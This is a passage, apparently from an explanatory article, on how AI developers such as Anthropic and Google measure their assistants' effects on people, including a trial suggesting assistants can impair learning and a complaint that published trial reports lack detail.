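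Anthropic's main published trial of this kind, by Shen and Tamkin, had a less favorable result, which suggests that assistants like the company's own can impair learning. Anthropic published it prominently. The company had earlier estimated from user conversations that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. Anthropic suggests that AI may save time on familiar work but hinder people who are learning something new. Google has tested its tutors in British and Sierra Leonean schools and its patent tool in law firms, so all three companies have now measured some human outcomes.

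Lawmakers and evaluators have concentrated on safety. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in California and New York require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Most evaluation methods compare AI systems with one another instead of measuring their effects on people. The trials that do involve people often test whether AI would help someone cause harm, which is how the UK AI Safety Institute described them in 2024. Seven of the 16 studies in Paskov's interviews examined potential misuse.

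Published accounts of these trials often lack detail. One interviewee complained that developers' reports on new models may not specify whether participants had a day or a week for a task, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or made a detailed plan. Some secrecy is justified when the task involves biological weapons, but a company has much less reason for it when testing whether its assistant helps students learn.
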